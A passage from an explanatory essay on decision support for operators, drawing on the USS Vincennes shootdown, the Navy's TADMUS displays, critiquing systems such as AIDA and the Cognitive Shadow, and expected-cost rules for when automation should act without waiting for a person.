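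The main attraction of ecological displays, which show how readings should relate to each other, is that they can reveal faults nobody foresaw. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that conventional methods explicitly identify only the information operators need for anticipated events. A designer cannot list every way a tank might lose water, but any leak upsets the balance between inflow, outflow and level. The display still needs the right sensors. At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the coolant level in the core, so a better display of the available readings could not have shown it directly.

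### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's computers.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that was also a military base. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim another made the ship lean heavily.

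| Cue | What the crew believed | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | It had sent a military code that Iranian F-14s used | The airliner sent only a civil code |
| Position | It was off the line that airliners normally followed | It was inside a corridor 20 miles wide, 3.4 miles from the centre |
| Radio | It was ignoring repeated warnings | It did not reply; the pilot was probably not monitoring the civil distress frequency |
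| Radar emissions | There were none, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off | The ship detected none |
| Speed | It was accelerating, and later reports gave 445 knots | It was flying at about 385 knots when the ship fired |
| Altitude | It was descending | It climbed until the missiles hit |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but his equipment kept interrogating the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on. The display may also have made the airliner's position look more suspicious than it was, because it showed the wide corridor as a single line.

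The altitude error is the hardest to explain. The ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing from 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles away to 11,000 feet at 15 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the ship launched its first missile. Yet between 15 and 12 miles, an operator began to report that the aircraft was descending.

The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, but the gunboats took up much of his attention, and one reviewing general estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

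The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. It appeared on a small readout at each console, including that of his chief adviser on air defence. The adviser passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout. He said afterwards of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Medical experts consulted by the investigators suggested that the operator unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The inquiry also considered a simpler mistake, that he had read out distances and others had taken them for altitudes. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives another explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, which the system had since given to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support. It shows that an operator briefly selected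 track 4474 when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the wrong speed in the crew's reports. However, the inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships.

Whichever explanation is right, an arrow beside the aircraft's symbol could have exposed the error, though it is less clear whether it would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report alone probably didn't determine the decision to fire, since an attacker could also have struck from the true altitude. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry before Crowe did, thought the report might have been pivotal. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

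A nearby frigate, USS Sides, also tracked the climb. Its captain judged the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. With the invented ratios for the approaching aircraft, mistaking a climb for a descent multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 16. This supports Crist's view, although the captain of the Vincennes had several other reasons for suspicion. Both Crowe and the investigators recommended considering whether to show altitude on the large screens.

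### The Navy's prototype

After the shootdown, the US Navy set up a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which produced a new display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display's design and first test.

Earlier research in the programme found that officers mostly assessed a situation by matching it to ones they had met before. This matching accounted for 87% of the information they exchanged during assessment, and building a story to explain what they saw accounted for another 12%. In tests with existing equipment, experienced officers mixed up track numbers, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first impression of a threat whatever they learned later. The crew of the Vincennes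 may have made all three mistakes.

The designers decided that the new system should neither filter the data much nor make the decisions. It mainly rearranged what the ship already knew:

- The *map* shows each aircraft and ship with a colour and shape for its identity and threat. Officers can add air corridors and past courses.
- The *priority panel* is a row of buttons for the most urgent contacts. The buttons change places as priorities change, which should keep an officer from fixating on one contact.
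- The *track profile* plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its history whenever an officer selects it. It also shows how far the weapons on each side can reach. Flight 655 would have appeared as a steadily rising line.
- The *track summary* gives the current readings, with an arrow that shows whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or level.
- The *response manager* is a timeline of planned actions. It shows when the crew should take each one and which ones they have already taken.
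- The *basis for assessment* lists the evidence for and against the current judgement of a contact, what is still unknown, and what an officer must assume to accept that judgement.

The last module is for cases where the cues conflict. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, an officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down might prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look.

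Eight teams of experienced officers tested an earlier version, which had no map of its own. Each team worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype beside their usual displays and two without it. In the early and middle parts, teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the contacts that independent experts considered critical. The difference disappeared in the late part, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive actions against imminent threats in time.

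Officers also talked less when they used the prototype. About a fifth of all messages were clarifications, and with the prototype fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or identity. In their summary, Morrison and colleagues report significantly fewer clarifying messages, but the significance test in their results is for messages that passed on sensor data. Both changes would make sense if officers could see for themselves what they previously had to ask about.

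More defensive actions are an improvement only if the extra ones are justified, because a display that made officers quicker to see threats, real or not, would also increase them. The teams did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar at more aircraft, which suggests that they had not simply become more aggressive. But Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that led to the programme. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding such mistakes, though their ratings are weaker evidence than a measured drop in mistakes would be.

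The test also could not show which modules helped. One module, a panel that compared a contact with known threats, was so unpopular that the designers dropped it.

### Reactor crews and unexpected faults

Lau and colleagues tested ecological displays on a realistic simulator of a boiling-water reactor. Six licensed crews used three kinds of display: a computer version of the plant's original panels, an improved version with some added graphics, and ecological displays of the turbine side of the plant. The plant's procedures covered the fault in only half of the scenarios.

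The ecological displays clearly helped only when operators were watching for a fault that the procedures did not cover and no alarm had yet sounded. Once the alarms began, all three displays gave similar results. The researchers suggest that this later phase may have involved less problem-solving and more routine work, such as carrying out planned actions. The controls for those actions were also the same with every display.

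Catherine Burns, one of the researchers, led a separate analysis of situation awareness in the same experiment, which also found a benefit only for faults that the procedures didn't cover. The theory predicts the largest gain for these faults, and operators have the least other help with them. But each crew worked through each combination of display and scenario type only once, so every average is based on six observations. A process expert also scored the turbine operators while watching them work, and could presumably see which display they were using.

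According to Anokhin (2017), ecological displays considerably reduced operators' mental load, reaction times and errors in experiments at nuclear plants.

### Noticing what has changed

The captain of the Vincennes had to switch his attention between gunboats and an aircraft. A person who returns to a screen after an interruption sees the current readings but may not know which have changed. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a simple remedy with 22 students, who supervised a simulated vessel that held its position automatically with thrusters.

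The students watched nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from doing nothing to detaching the vessel. In half of the scenarios, they spent the last two minutes before the alarm on another task. In half of the scenarios, the screen showed an arrow beside any reading that had changed substantially.

| | Correct, no arrows | Correct, arrows | Seconds to respond, no arrows | Seconds to respond, arrows |
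|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 58% | 78% | 26.4 | 23.9 |
| Not interrupted | 80% | 70% | 14.6 | about 15 |

After an interruption, the arrows brought students' accuracy back to about the level of those who had watched throughout. They reduced the delay by only 2.5 seconds, a gain significant only in a one-tailed test, and students still took about nine seconds longer than without an interruption. The arrows showed what had changed, but students still had to remember what they had been doing and work out what the changes meant.

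Students who had watched the screen throughout got no benefit from the arrows. They were less accurate with them, though not significantly, and complained that the arrows were distracting and gave them more to attend to. It may therefore be better to show such arrows only when an operator returns to the screen. The system would have to detect that the operator had been away, and van der Kleij and colleagues suggest it could do this by tracking eye movements.

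### What a better display costs

The distracting arrows are a mild case of clutter. Operators have to look past anything added to help with one judgement when they make another. Drawing several cues as one object can also make a single cue harder to read, so operators may need the separate numbers as well, which take up more of the screen.

Operators also have to learn what the shapes mean. The reactor crews had six hours of training and a one-hour refresher before their first scenario. That much training is easier to justify for displays that a plant will use for years than for equipment that a crew will use only in rare emergencies.

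Adding a new display can make people worse at recognising a problem. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison in which everyone who had only a standard patient monitor recognised a case of blood loss, but three people who also had a new display missed it. The designers then rearranged the display to give priority to the information people had looked at most.

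Whether operators have time to use a display depends on its form. If the warship's officer needs two seconds for each line of a list, six lines take 12 seconds, too long when the aircraft is ten seconds away. The Navy officers found the prototype's graphical modules easier to use than the ones that were mostly text. A well-chosen picture can save time. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which drivers who had only a short look at a traffic situation understood it faster with an ecological display than with a conventional one. If operators may not have time even to glance at the whole picture, a designer could make the most valid cue the most prominent, so that an officer who relies on only one cue uses the best one.

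### Do operators look at the cues beside an assessment?

Many systems will state a conclusion anyway, and several of the findings so far suggest that showing the cues next to it may not stop operators from following wrong advice. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions despite accurate gauges on the same screen, and most of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis in Manzey's life-support experiment had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The adviser on the Vincennes relied on a colleague rather than a machine, but he also failed to check the altitude, which was displayed correctly on the console in front of him.

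People may also stop looking at the original readings once they have something more convenient. In the patient-monitoring comparison, eight participants with the new display did not use the standard monitor at all, even though the new display only rearranged information. An automated conclusion is more convenient still, so it may make people even less likely to check the readings.

In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment with uncrewed vehicles, however, greater transparency about the advice helped people judge it. The Navy officers said the basis for assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, but they spent more of their time on the modules they could take in quickly.

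Visible cues are therefore not enough to prevent commission errors, but a better arrangement might be. Neither experiment showed the conflict between the cues and the conclusion in a single picture. Skitka's students had to compare an instruction with a separate gauge, and Manzey's had to open the readings one by one and work out whether they fitted the diagnosis. With the bars for the approaching aircraft, a wrong "hostile" label would appear beside a longer row of evidence for "not hostile", so the officer could notice the mismatch without calculating anything.

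This would work only if the label and the bars could conflict. If the program misread the altitude and used the same wrong value for both, they would match, and the bars would make the error more convincing unless the officer could also see the aircraft climbing on its recorded track.

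## Can automation point out an operator's shortcuts and errors?

An officer can overlook evidence even when a display lays it out well. A program that uses *critiquing* waits until the officer has classified the aircraft, compares that judgement with the cues, and displays a warning only if the judgement is probably wrong. The officer therefore makes the first assessment alone, with no advice to accept in place of thinking.

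### How a critiquing system works

A spelling checker is a familiar example. The writer writes, the program marks likely errors, and the writer decides what to do about them. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, describes the same order for expert work, with the user proposing a decision and the system then reviewing it. On the warship, it could work like this:

1. The officer looks at the cues and enters a classification.
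2. The program compares the classification with a standard, such as its own calculation or a set of rules.
3. If it finds no important difference, nothing appears on the screen.
4. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the program displays a warning and the reason for it, such as the civil transponder code.
5. The officer keeps or changes the classification.

Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for the Canadian military, distinguishes two kinds of critiquing system. A *comparative* critic works out its own answer and reports where the user's differs. An *analytical* critic checks the user's answer for known faults without producing one of its own, as the kitchen design program JANUS did when it checked for badly arranged units.

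A comparative critic can be a nuisance when several answers are good, because it may warn about a sound plan that merely differs from its own. This is more of a problem when choosing how to respond to an aircraft than when identifying it, since the aircraft is either hostile or not. An analytical critic avoids this problem and can work with partial knowledge. For example, it might have a rule that aircraft with a civil code are rarely hostile, even if it can't classify an aircraft itself. But it can catch only the kinds of error that its designers thought of.

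Irandoust also distinguishes critics from tutors. A tutor teaches new skills, whereas a critic reminds experts of skills they already have but neglected to use. A critic would suit the poorer performers in the naval simulation, whose problem was partly inconsistency.

### Identifying antibodies in blood

The best-known test of critiquing comes from blood banks. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with red cells whose surface markers are known, then infers from the pattern of reactions which antibodies could be present. Missing one can lead to a dangerous transfusion.

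*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists using a critiquing system with those who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with critiques made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). The program checked the technologists' intermediate steps as well as their final answers, so it could warn them when they ruled out an antibody without good grounds or stopped before excluding the alternatives.

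*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), the same group's fuller account, reports that technologists also did better with the critiques on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. This is the most encouraging part of the result, because people usually do worse with wrong recommendations than with no aid. A person who has already worked through the evidence may cope better with a gap in the program's knowledge. Still, a single case is weak evidence, and the technologists did not have to answer within seconds.

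Antibody identification also follows a clear procedure, so it is easier to write rules for it than for most medical problems. Irandoust cites researchers who found critiquing less promising for complex medical diagnosis and suspected that this was why critiquing systems had not caught on.

### Learning the operator's own policy

In many jobs, nobody can write down a good standard for a program to check decisions against. *Cognitive shadow* (Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury, 2013) proposed deriving one from the operator's own past decisions. The tool, also called the Cognitive Shadow, uses policy capturing to learn how an operator usually decides, and warns the operator when a new decision departs from that pattern. A model of a person's judgment often outperforms the person because it is more consistent, so a disagreement between them may mean the person has made an error.

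To set up the tool, the operator decides a series of cases. The program fits several kinds of model to these decisions, from simple regression to decision trees and neural networks, and can use whichever predicts them best. It then predicts the operator's answer to each new case and displays a warning if the operator's actual answer is different. A later version also shows which cues contributed most to the prediction.

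The program can also show its prediction as a recommendation before the operator decides. In *Comparing two decision support modes using the Cognitive Shadow online policy-capturing system* (2020), Labonté, Lafond and colleagues had participants assess the threat from simulated aircraft with warnings after their decisions, recommendations beforehand, or no aid. Warnings made people more accurate, but recommendations were no better than having no aid. The warned participants kept their advantage when the researchers removed the tool without notice. They trusted the tool less at first than participants who received recommendations, but the difference soon faded. Neither arrangement affected workload.

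The lasting gain suggests that the warnings helped people apply their own rule more consistently. The program's predictions also became more accurate with warnings, as they should if people became more consistent. Recommendations might make the model less accurate, because if an operator accepts a wrong one, the program may learn from its own mistake as though it were the operator's judgement. The experiment does not show whether this happened.

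### Deciding whether to land

Several of the same researchers have tried the tool on a decision that pilots often get wrong. If an aircraft's speed or path is well off target shortly before landing, the approach is unstable and the crew may need to *go around* (break off the landing and climb away). *Policy Capturing to Support Pilot Decision-Making* (Marois, Lafond and colleagues, 2023) reports that models of individual pilots predicted about 89% of their decisions on simulated cases, and a model of the group reached 100%. A group's majority is often easier to predict because one pilot's slip rarely changes it.

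In *Pilots' decision-making during unstabilized approaches*, Salvan, Marois and colleagues (2022) also tested whether warnings changed decisions. Four pilots with an average of 18.8 years' experience each decided 50 cases, described by 21 features such as wind, speed and engine power. In 30 new cases, a model trained on all 200 decisions warned them when they departed from the group's pattern. Their median accuracy rose from 86.67% to 90% after the warnings. The average gain was 3.1 percentage points, or about one case per pilot.

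This is weak evidence that the warnings improved the pilots' decisions. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one most of the four pilots gave, so a warning that moved a pilot towards the others would nearly always count as an improvement. They report the gain as statistically significant, but with four pilots an exact version of their test could not reach the usual threshold even if all four improved. The model's 96.67% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the majority chose to land in 27 of the 30 cases and a program that always answered "land" would have scored 90%. The one case the model got wrong was a go-around.

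*Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions* (Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues) describes an experiment in which four pilots flew approaches in a more realistic simulator. The experimenter paused the flight at 1,000 feet, and again at 500 feet if the pilot had continued, and asked the pilot whether to land. The best model predicted 99.8% of the 63 usable decisions, though the researchers warn that it may have fitted accidental features of such a small sample.

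The researchers also told the pilots beforehand to fly an approach that would lead to a landing or to a go-around, so the model may reflect how the pilots set up each outcome rather than how they would judge an approach that went wrong by itself. The study shows that the tool can collect and model decisions from a live simulator, but it does not show that the tool would help a crew.

### When the policy itself is wrong

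A model of an operator can show when the operator departs from their usual policy, but it can't show that the policy is wrong. If an officer always treats silent aircraft as hostile, the program will learn to predict that judgment. It then won't warn the officer who mistakes an airliner with a broken radio for a hostile aircraft, and it may issue a warning if the officer correctly judges such an aircraft to be civilian.

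In the lens model, the warnings can raise consistency (S) but not knowledge (G). An officer with a knowledge of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.7, in an environment with a predictability of 0.9, has an achievement of about 0.32. Perfect consistency would raise that to only 0.45, a gain about half as large as the more knowledgeable operator's in the original example.

Landing decisions show how serious this limit could be. Salvan and colleagues cite a study in which only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. A model trained on such decisions could learn that pilots almost always land, and would then be most likely to warn the rare pilot who goes around. Asking pilots how they decide may not help either. The researchers used a rule drawn from interviews with expert pilots to balance the cases between landings and go-arounds, but the pilots chose to land in about 90% of them.

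Even an operator's lapses can become part of the learned policy if they mostly go in one direction. Schulze and colleagues had participants classify contacts at sea by counting suspicious features. The participants made about as many mistakes in the training scenario, when they could see the rule, as they did later from memory. This suggests that they had trouble applying the rule rather than remembering it, although they had also had less practice during training.

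Suppose a participant overlooks each suspicious feature 15% of the time. If a contact has exactly five such features, the minimum for "suspect", the chance of counting them all is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The participant will usually label such a contact "uncertain", and a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. It would then warn the participant when they had counted correctly. In this task, a program could avoid the problem by applying the known rule instead of learning from participants' labels.

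A model of a group of operators can expose one operator's bad habit if colleagues do not share it. The pilots in Salvan's study liked the idea of a community of experts endorsing or challenging their decisions. But if everyone learned the same wrong rule from the same instructor, the error can be detected only by comparing their decisions with the true outcomes or an independent standard.

### How often the warnings would appear

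A program that predicts an operator's choices poorly will interrupt often. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) had 44 students and university employees choose how an aircraft should avoid bad weather. Participants could stay on course or take one of three diversions, and they decided for themselves how to weigh safety margins against fuel. The program built a separate model of each person from 150 cases. In 20 new cases, it then displayed a recommendation whenever the person's choice differed from its prediction.

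The researchers also tried a new way of training the model. In the last 20 training cases, all participants chose the best option and the second best, then changed one feature so that they would prefer the second. These altered cases were meant to show the model where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. The researchers used them to train the models for only half of the participants.

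| | Ordinary training cases | With altered cases |
|---|---|---|
| First choices that matched the model | 72% | 59% |
| Choices that led to a recommendation | 28% | 41% |
| Final choices that matched the model | 86% | 72% |

The new method did not help on average. When the researchers built both kinds of model for every participant, the difference was smaller and not significant. The altered cases improved the models more when people had made small changes, which kept the cases close to the tipping point.

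Going by these averages, people accepted about half of the recommendations with ordinary training and a third with the altered cases. There were no correct answers, so we can't tell whether people who changed their minds had noticed a mistake or just gone along with the recommendation. Either way, getting a recommendation on more than a quarter of cases would be a heavy burden for an operator in a hurry.

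One remedy is for the program to estimate when its predictions are reliable. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* describes an extension of the Cognitive Shadow in which a second model learns where the first tends to be wrong. On the warship, the first model might predict the officer's decisions well over open ocean but badly near an airport. The second model would rate the predictions near the airport as unreliable, and the program could then withhold warnings there or mark them as doubtful.

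*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that people can't tell from an AI's average accuracy whether a particular recommendation is right, so they need signals that vary from case to case. According to the simulator study of landing decisions, showing a system's confidence improved expert pilots' decisions in one earlier experiment but had no effect on novices in another.

The new extension has not yet had such a test. Schulze and colleagues' participants worked without it to provide a baseline for later experiments. In the three main scenarios, they answered 59% to 67% of true-or-false questions about the situation correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they were somewhat overconfident, which shows why operators may not know when to ask for help. But a reliability estimate has the same weakness as the model it describes. If it measures only how well the program predicts the officer, the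 program will be rated highly even when the officer makes the same mistake every time.

### Detecting the shortcut itself

A more ambitious program would identify the officer's shortcut instead of only warning that an answer is probably wrong. For example, it would point out that the officer has classified an aircraft as hostile from its descent alone, without looking at the transponder code.

An operator who never looked at a decisive cue may have taken a shortcut. A program can easily record this if operators have to click to see each reading, as in the life-support simulations. If everything is already on the screen, the program would need eye tracking. But operators can look at a cue without using it, as Manzey's life-support experiment showed.

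Another sign of a shortcut is that one cue decides every answer, whatever the others indicate. Most cases can't reveal this because their cues agree, so every strategy leads to the same judgement. The program needs cases in which the cues conflict, like the ones Bryant used to tell his participants' strategies apart. Suppose the civil code points one way but the other cues together clearly outweigh it. Allowing for slips, an officer who uses only the code will follow it 90% of the time, while one who combines all the cues will follow it 10% of the time. Each time the officer follows the code in such a case, the evidence for the shortcut grows ninefold, so two such answers favour it by 81 to 1.

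Those cases are hard to find. If they make up one aircraft in 50, an officer will see about 100 aircraft, on average, before encountering two. A simulator could supply them in an hour, but most of Bryant's participants changed strategies, so a shortcut identified in training might not be the one the officer uses at sea. The program could also ask the officer which single change would make them classify the aircraft differently, as in the weather experiment. An officer who always names the transponder code is probably relying on it.

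A shortcut may not need correcting, even if the program has identified it correctly. Take-the-best often gives the same answer as using all the cues, and a warning would then only waste time. The program should therefore intervene only when the neglected cues could change the answer. Detecting those cases requires a sound way of combining the cues, which policy capturing alone does not provide.

Nobody seems to have tested a program that works out which heuristic an operator is using and points it out while there is still time to act, but researchers have tested parts of this. The antibody program could warn technologists who skipped steps. In *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, Balla and Setzer describe a system that matches a forecaster's past errors against a library of known biases. If someone's forecasts are always too high, for example, it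 reports the likely bias to that person. The system needs the true outcomes, and an air-defence officer rarely learns many of those. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) tested an assistant that gives feedback while people are still searching for evidence, in two experiments with 54 people each.

### Teaching operators to question themselves

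Operators can also learn to criticise their own assessments. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998) describes a method that Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson developed for naval officers as part of the programme that produced the TADMUS displays. It is based on the view that experienced people first recognise a situation and should then examine that first impression only if it is worth the time.

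The officer first quickly checks whether there is time before a decision is necessary, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or puzzling. If any answer is no, the officer acts on the first impression. Otherwise, the officer builds a story that explains the evidence, looks for gaps and conflicts in it, and asks what would have to be true for the story to hold. The officer also prepares a plan in case the story is wrong.

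Suppose the officer thinks the approaching aircraft is attacking, even though its civil code and airliner-like speed conflict with that assessment. An attacker could be copying a civil code and also imitating an airliner's flight, but the more of these explanations the assessment depends on, the less the officer should trust it. In one exercise, an instructor tells officers that an infallible crystal ball shows their assessment is wrong, and they have to explain how it could be wrong.

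In two tests, training led naval officers to notice more evidence against their assessments and to think of more alternatives. Both habits are useful, but thinking of more alternatives does not guarantee choosing the right one. Unlike critiquing software, a trained officer can question a policy as well as a lapse. The main weakness is that the officer has to remember to do so, and the quick test takes a few seconds.

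### Making people decide first

An interface can force people to stop and think before they accept advice, an approach known as *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 participants, showing the AI's advice only on request, only after a delay, or only after the person had made an initial decision. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply adding explanations to the advice, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. However, participants liked the most effective designs least.

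Later work only partly supports the approach. In the alien-medicine experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, answering before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but it took longer and did not clearly improve scores. Showing the advice after an initial answer seemed to help hurried luggage screeners. But committing to an answer can make people reject good advice as well as bad, and the clinicians in Campagner's data sets often did so. In a thesis on AI support for decisions, Zhang concludes that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the decision process.

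Critiquing also requires operators to judge first, but the program gives advice only when it finds a problem. This saves reading time, though operators could start to treat the absence of a warning as approval. If they trust the program to catch mistakes, they might also make a careless first judgement, which would remove the main benefit of critiquing.

### When a critique costs more than it saves

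Warnings can reduce accuracy even when a program catches most errors. Let *e* be the operator's error rate, *h* the share of errors that trigger a warning and *f* the share of correct judgements that trigger one. Let *c* be the share of warned errors that the operator corrects, and *w* the share of warned correct judgements that the operator abandons. Warnings improve accuracy only if

e × h × c > (1 − e) × f × w

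Suppose the program catches 80% of errors and wrongly questions 10% of correct judgements. The officer corrects three-quarters of the errors that trigger a warning but abandons a fifth of the correct judgements that do. For every 100 aircraft, the results depend on how good the officer was to begin with:

| | Officer wrong 10% of the time | Officer wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about errors | 8 | 1.6 |
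| Warnings about correct judgements | 9 | 9.8 |
| Errors corrected | 6 | 1.2 |
| Correct judgements abandoned | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Net change in correct judgements | +4.2 | −0.8 |

With these numbers, the warnings help only an officer who is wrong more than about 3% of the time. The better officer receives about six false warnings for every true one and would have good reason to ignore them. A designer could raise the threshold for warnings, but the program would then miss more errors.

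A critique also arrives late, because the operator has to judge first. Suppose an officer has ten seconds to classify an aircraft and takes six. Reading the warning, checking the cue and reconsidering might take another five, so the officer would reach the deadline undecided, possibly worse off than with no warning. Even when there is time, the warning draws attention away from the other aircraft on the screen.

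The program could intervene earlier, for example by marking the transponder code if the officer has not looked at it within three seconds. But the officer may have been about to look. Irandoust notes that critics that follow the user's work step by step interfere more than those that wait for a nearly finished answer. A sensible compromise would be to interrupt early only when a missed cue could change a decision with serious consequences, and to show no warning once there is too little time to use it. The program could record the warnings it withheld for the crew to review after the watch.

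## When should automation act without waiting for the operator?

When the operator has too little time to respond to a warning, the remaining option is a machine that acts by itself. Whether it should depends on how often its alarms are true, how often the operator would respond correctly in the time available, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Comparing the expected costs

Imagine a system that raises an alarm when it detects a danger, and a single action that would avert the danger. The comparison needs five quantities:

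- q is the probability that the alarm is true.
- m is the probability that the operator fails to act in time on a true alarm.
- f is the probability that the operator acts on a false alarm.
- C_F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- C_M is the cost of failing to act on a true one.

A machine that acts on every alarm goes wrong only when the alarm is false, so its expected cost per alarm is (1 − q) × C_F. An operator can go wrong in two ways, at an expected cost of q × m × C_M + (1 − q) × f × C_F. Automatic action is therefore better when

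(1 − q) × (1 − f) × C_F < q × m × C_M

Automation should act without waiting when the harm from false alarms that the operator would have rejected is less than the harm from true alarms that the operator would have missed. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a more general criterion, based on the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the automation.

In one invented case, a ferry's computer can slow the ship when it detects an obstacle. In another, a warship's computer can fire at an aircraft.

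| | Slowing the ferry | Firing a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are true (q) | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms the operator acts on (f) | 30% | 10% |
| Cost of a false action (C_F) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed action (C_M) | 100 | 1 |
| Automatic action is better if the operator misses more than | 0.08% of true alarms | 90% of true alarms |

Waiting for the ferry's captain to decide is justified only if the captain misses fewer than one in about 1,300 true alarms. Hardly anyone is that reliable, so the computer should slow the ship without waiting.

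The 90% figure for the missile is even less favourable to automation than it looks. An officer who misses 90% of true alarms acts on 10% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, and so isn't telling them apart. Half of the alarms are true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as acting on a false one, so firing at every alarm does as much harm as never firing. If officers really performed that badly, the navy would need to improve the alarm rather than automate the firing.

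The case for automatic action is weaker still for the approaching aircraft, which has a 6% probability of being hostile. Suppose that failing to stop an attacker is ten times as bad as shooting down an airliner, and that the officer would fire on 10% of harmless aircraft. Automatic fire would then be worse than leaving the decision to the officer, even if the officer never stopped an attacker in time.

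The time budget affects the result mainly through m, which may be small when the operator has minutes and close to 1 when the operator has one second. The formula assumes the machine carries out the action as well as a person would, and it leaves out gradual effects such as operators losing skill.

### When the operator gives no answer

The machine can also ask for the operator's approval or allow only a veto (levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's ladder). If the operator answers in time, the result is the same either way. If the operator stays silent, a system that needs approval fails to act on true alarms, at an expected cost of q × C_M, while a system with a veto acts on false ones, at an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F. The veto is better when

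q × C_M > (1 − q) × C_F

If silence is equally likely for true and false alarms, how often the operator is silent affects how much the choice of arrangement matters, but not which arrangement is better. For the ferry, the figures are 90 and 0.1, so the computer should slow the ship unless the captain objects. For the approaching aircraft, they are about 0.57 and 0.94, so the computer should hold fire unless the officer approves.

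### Rejected take-offs

During take-off, the time available for a decision can shrink to almost nothing within seconds. If an engine fails below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice an alert, work out what is wrong, decide and begin to stop. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the alert may be false.

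Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can be wrong, the pilot can misjudge the alert or be unable to decide whether it is true, and wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the situation. He calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded, and proved that under these assumptions neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority:

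- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

This fits the expected-cost rule. A pilot who hesitates at low speed still has plenty of runway to stop, but hesitating near V1 can send the aircraft off the end. The probability of acting too late rises as the aircraft accelerates, and at some speed it outweighs the risk that the computer's assessment is wrong.

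Inagaki also considered whether a better display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under time pressure. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found in an experiment that a plain "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than a conventional display. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority shifting between pilot and computer. When a response has to begin within two seconds, recommending an action may work better than describing the problem, but it may still not be enough.

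Either the operator or the computer must also decide when control shifts. If the operator must hand it over, doing so takes time and attention. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. The experiments in Inagaki's review had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch the automation on. In another, letting the computer choose seemed more beneficial if workload could change abruptly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Sudden changes and fatigue are common in emergencies, so these results support letting the computer step in unasked, at least as a backup.

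### Warning a driver or braking

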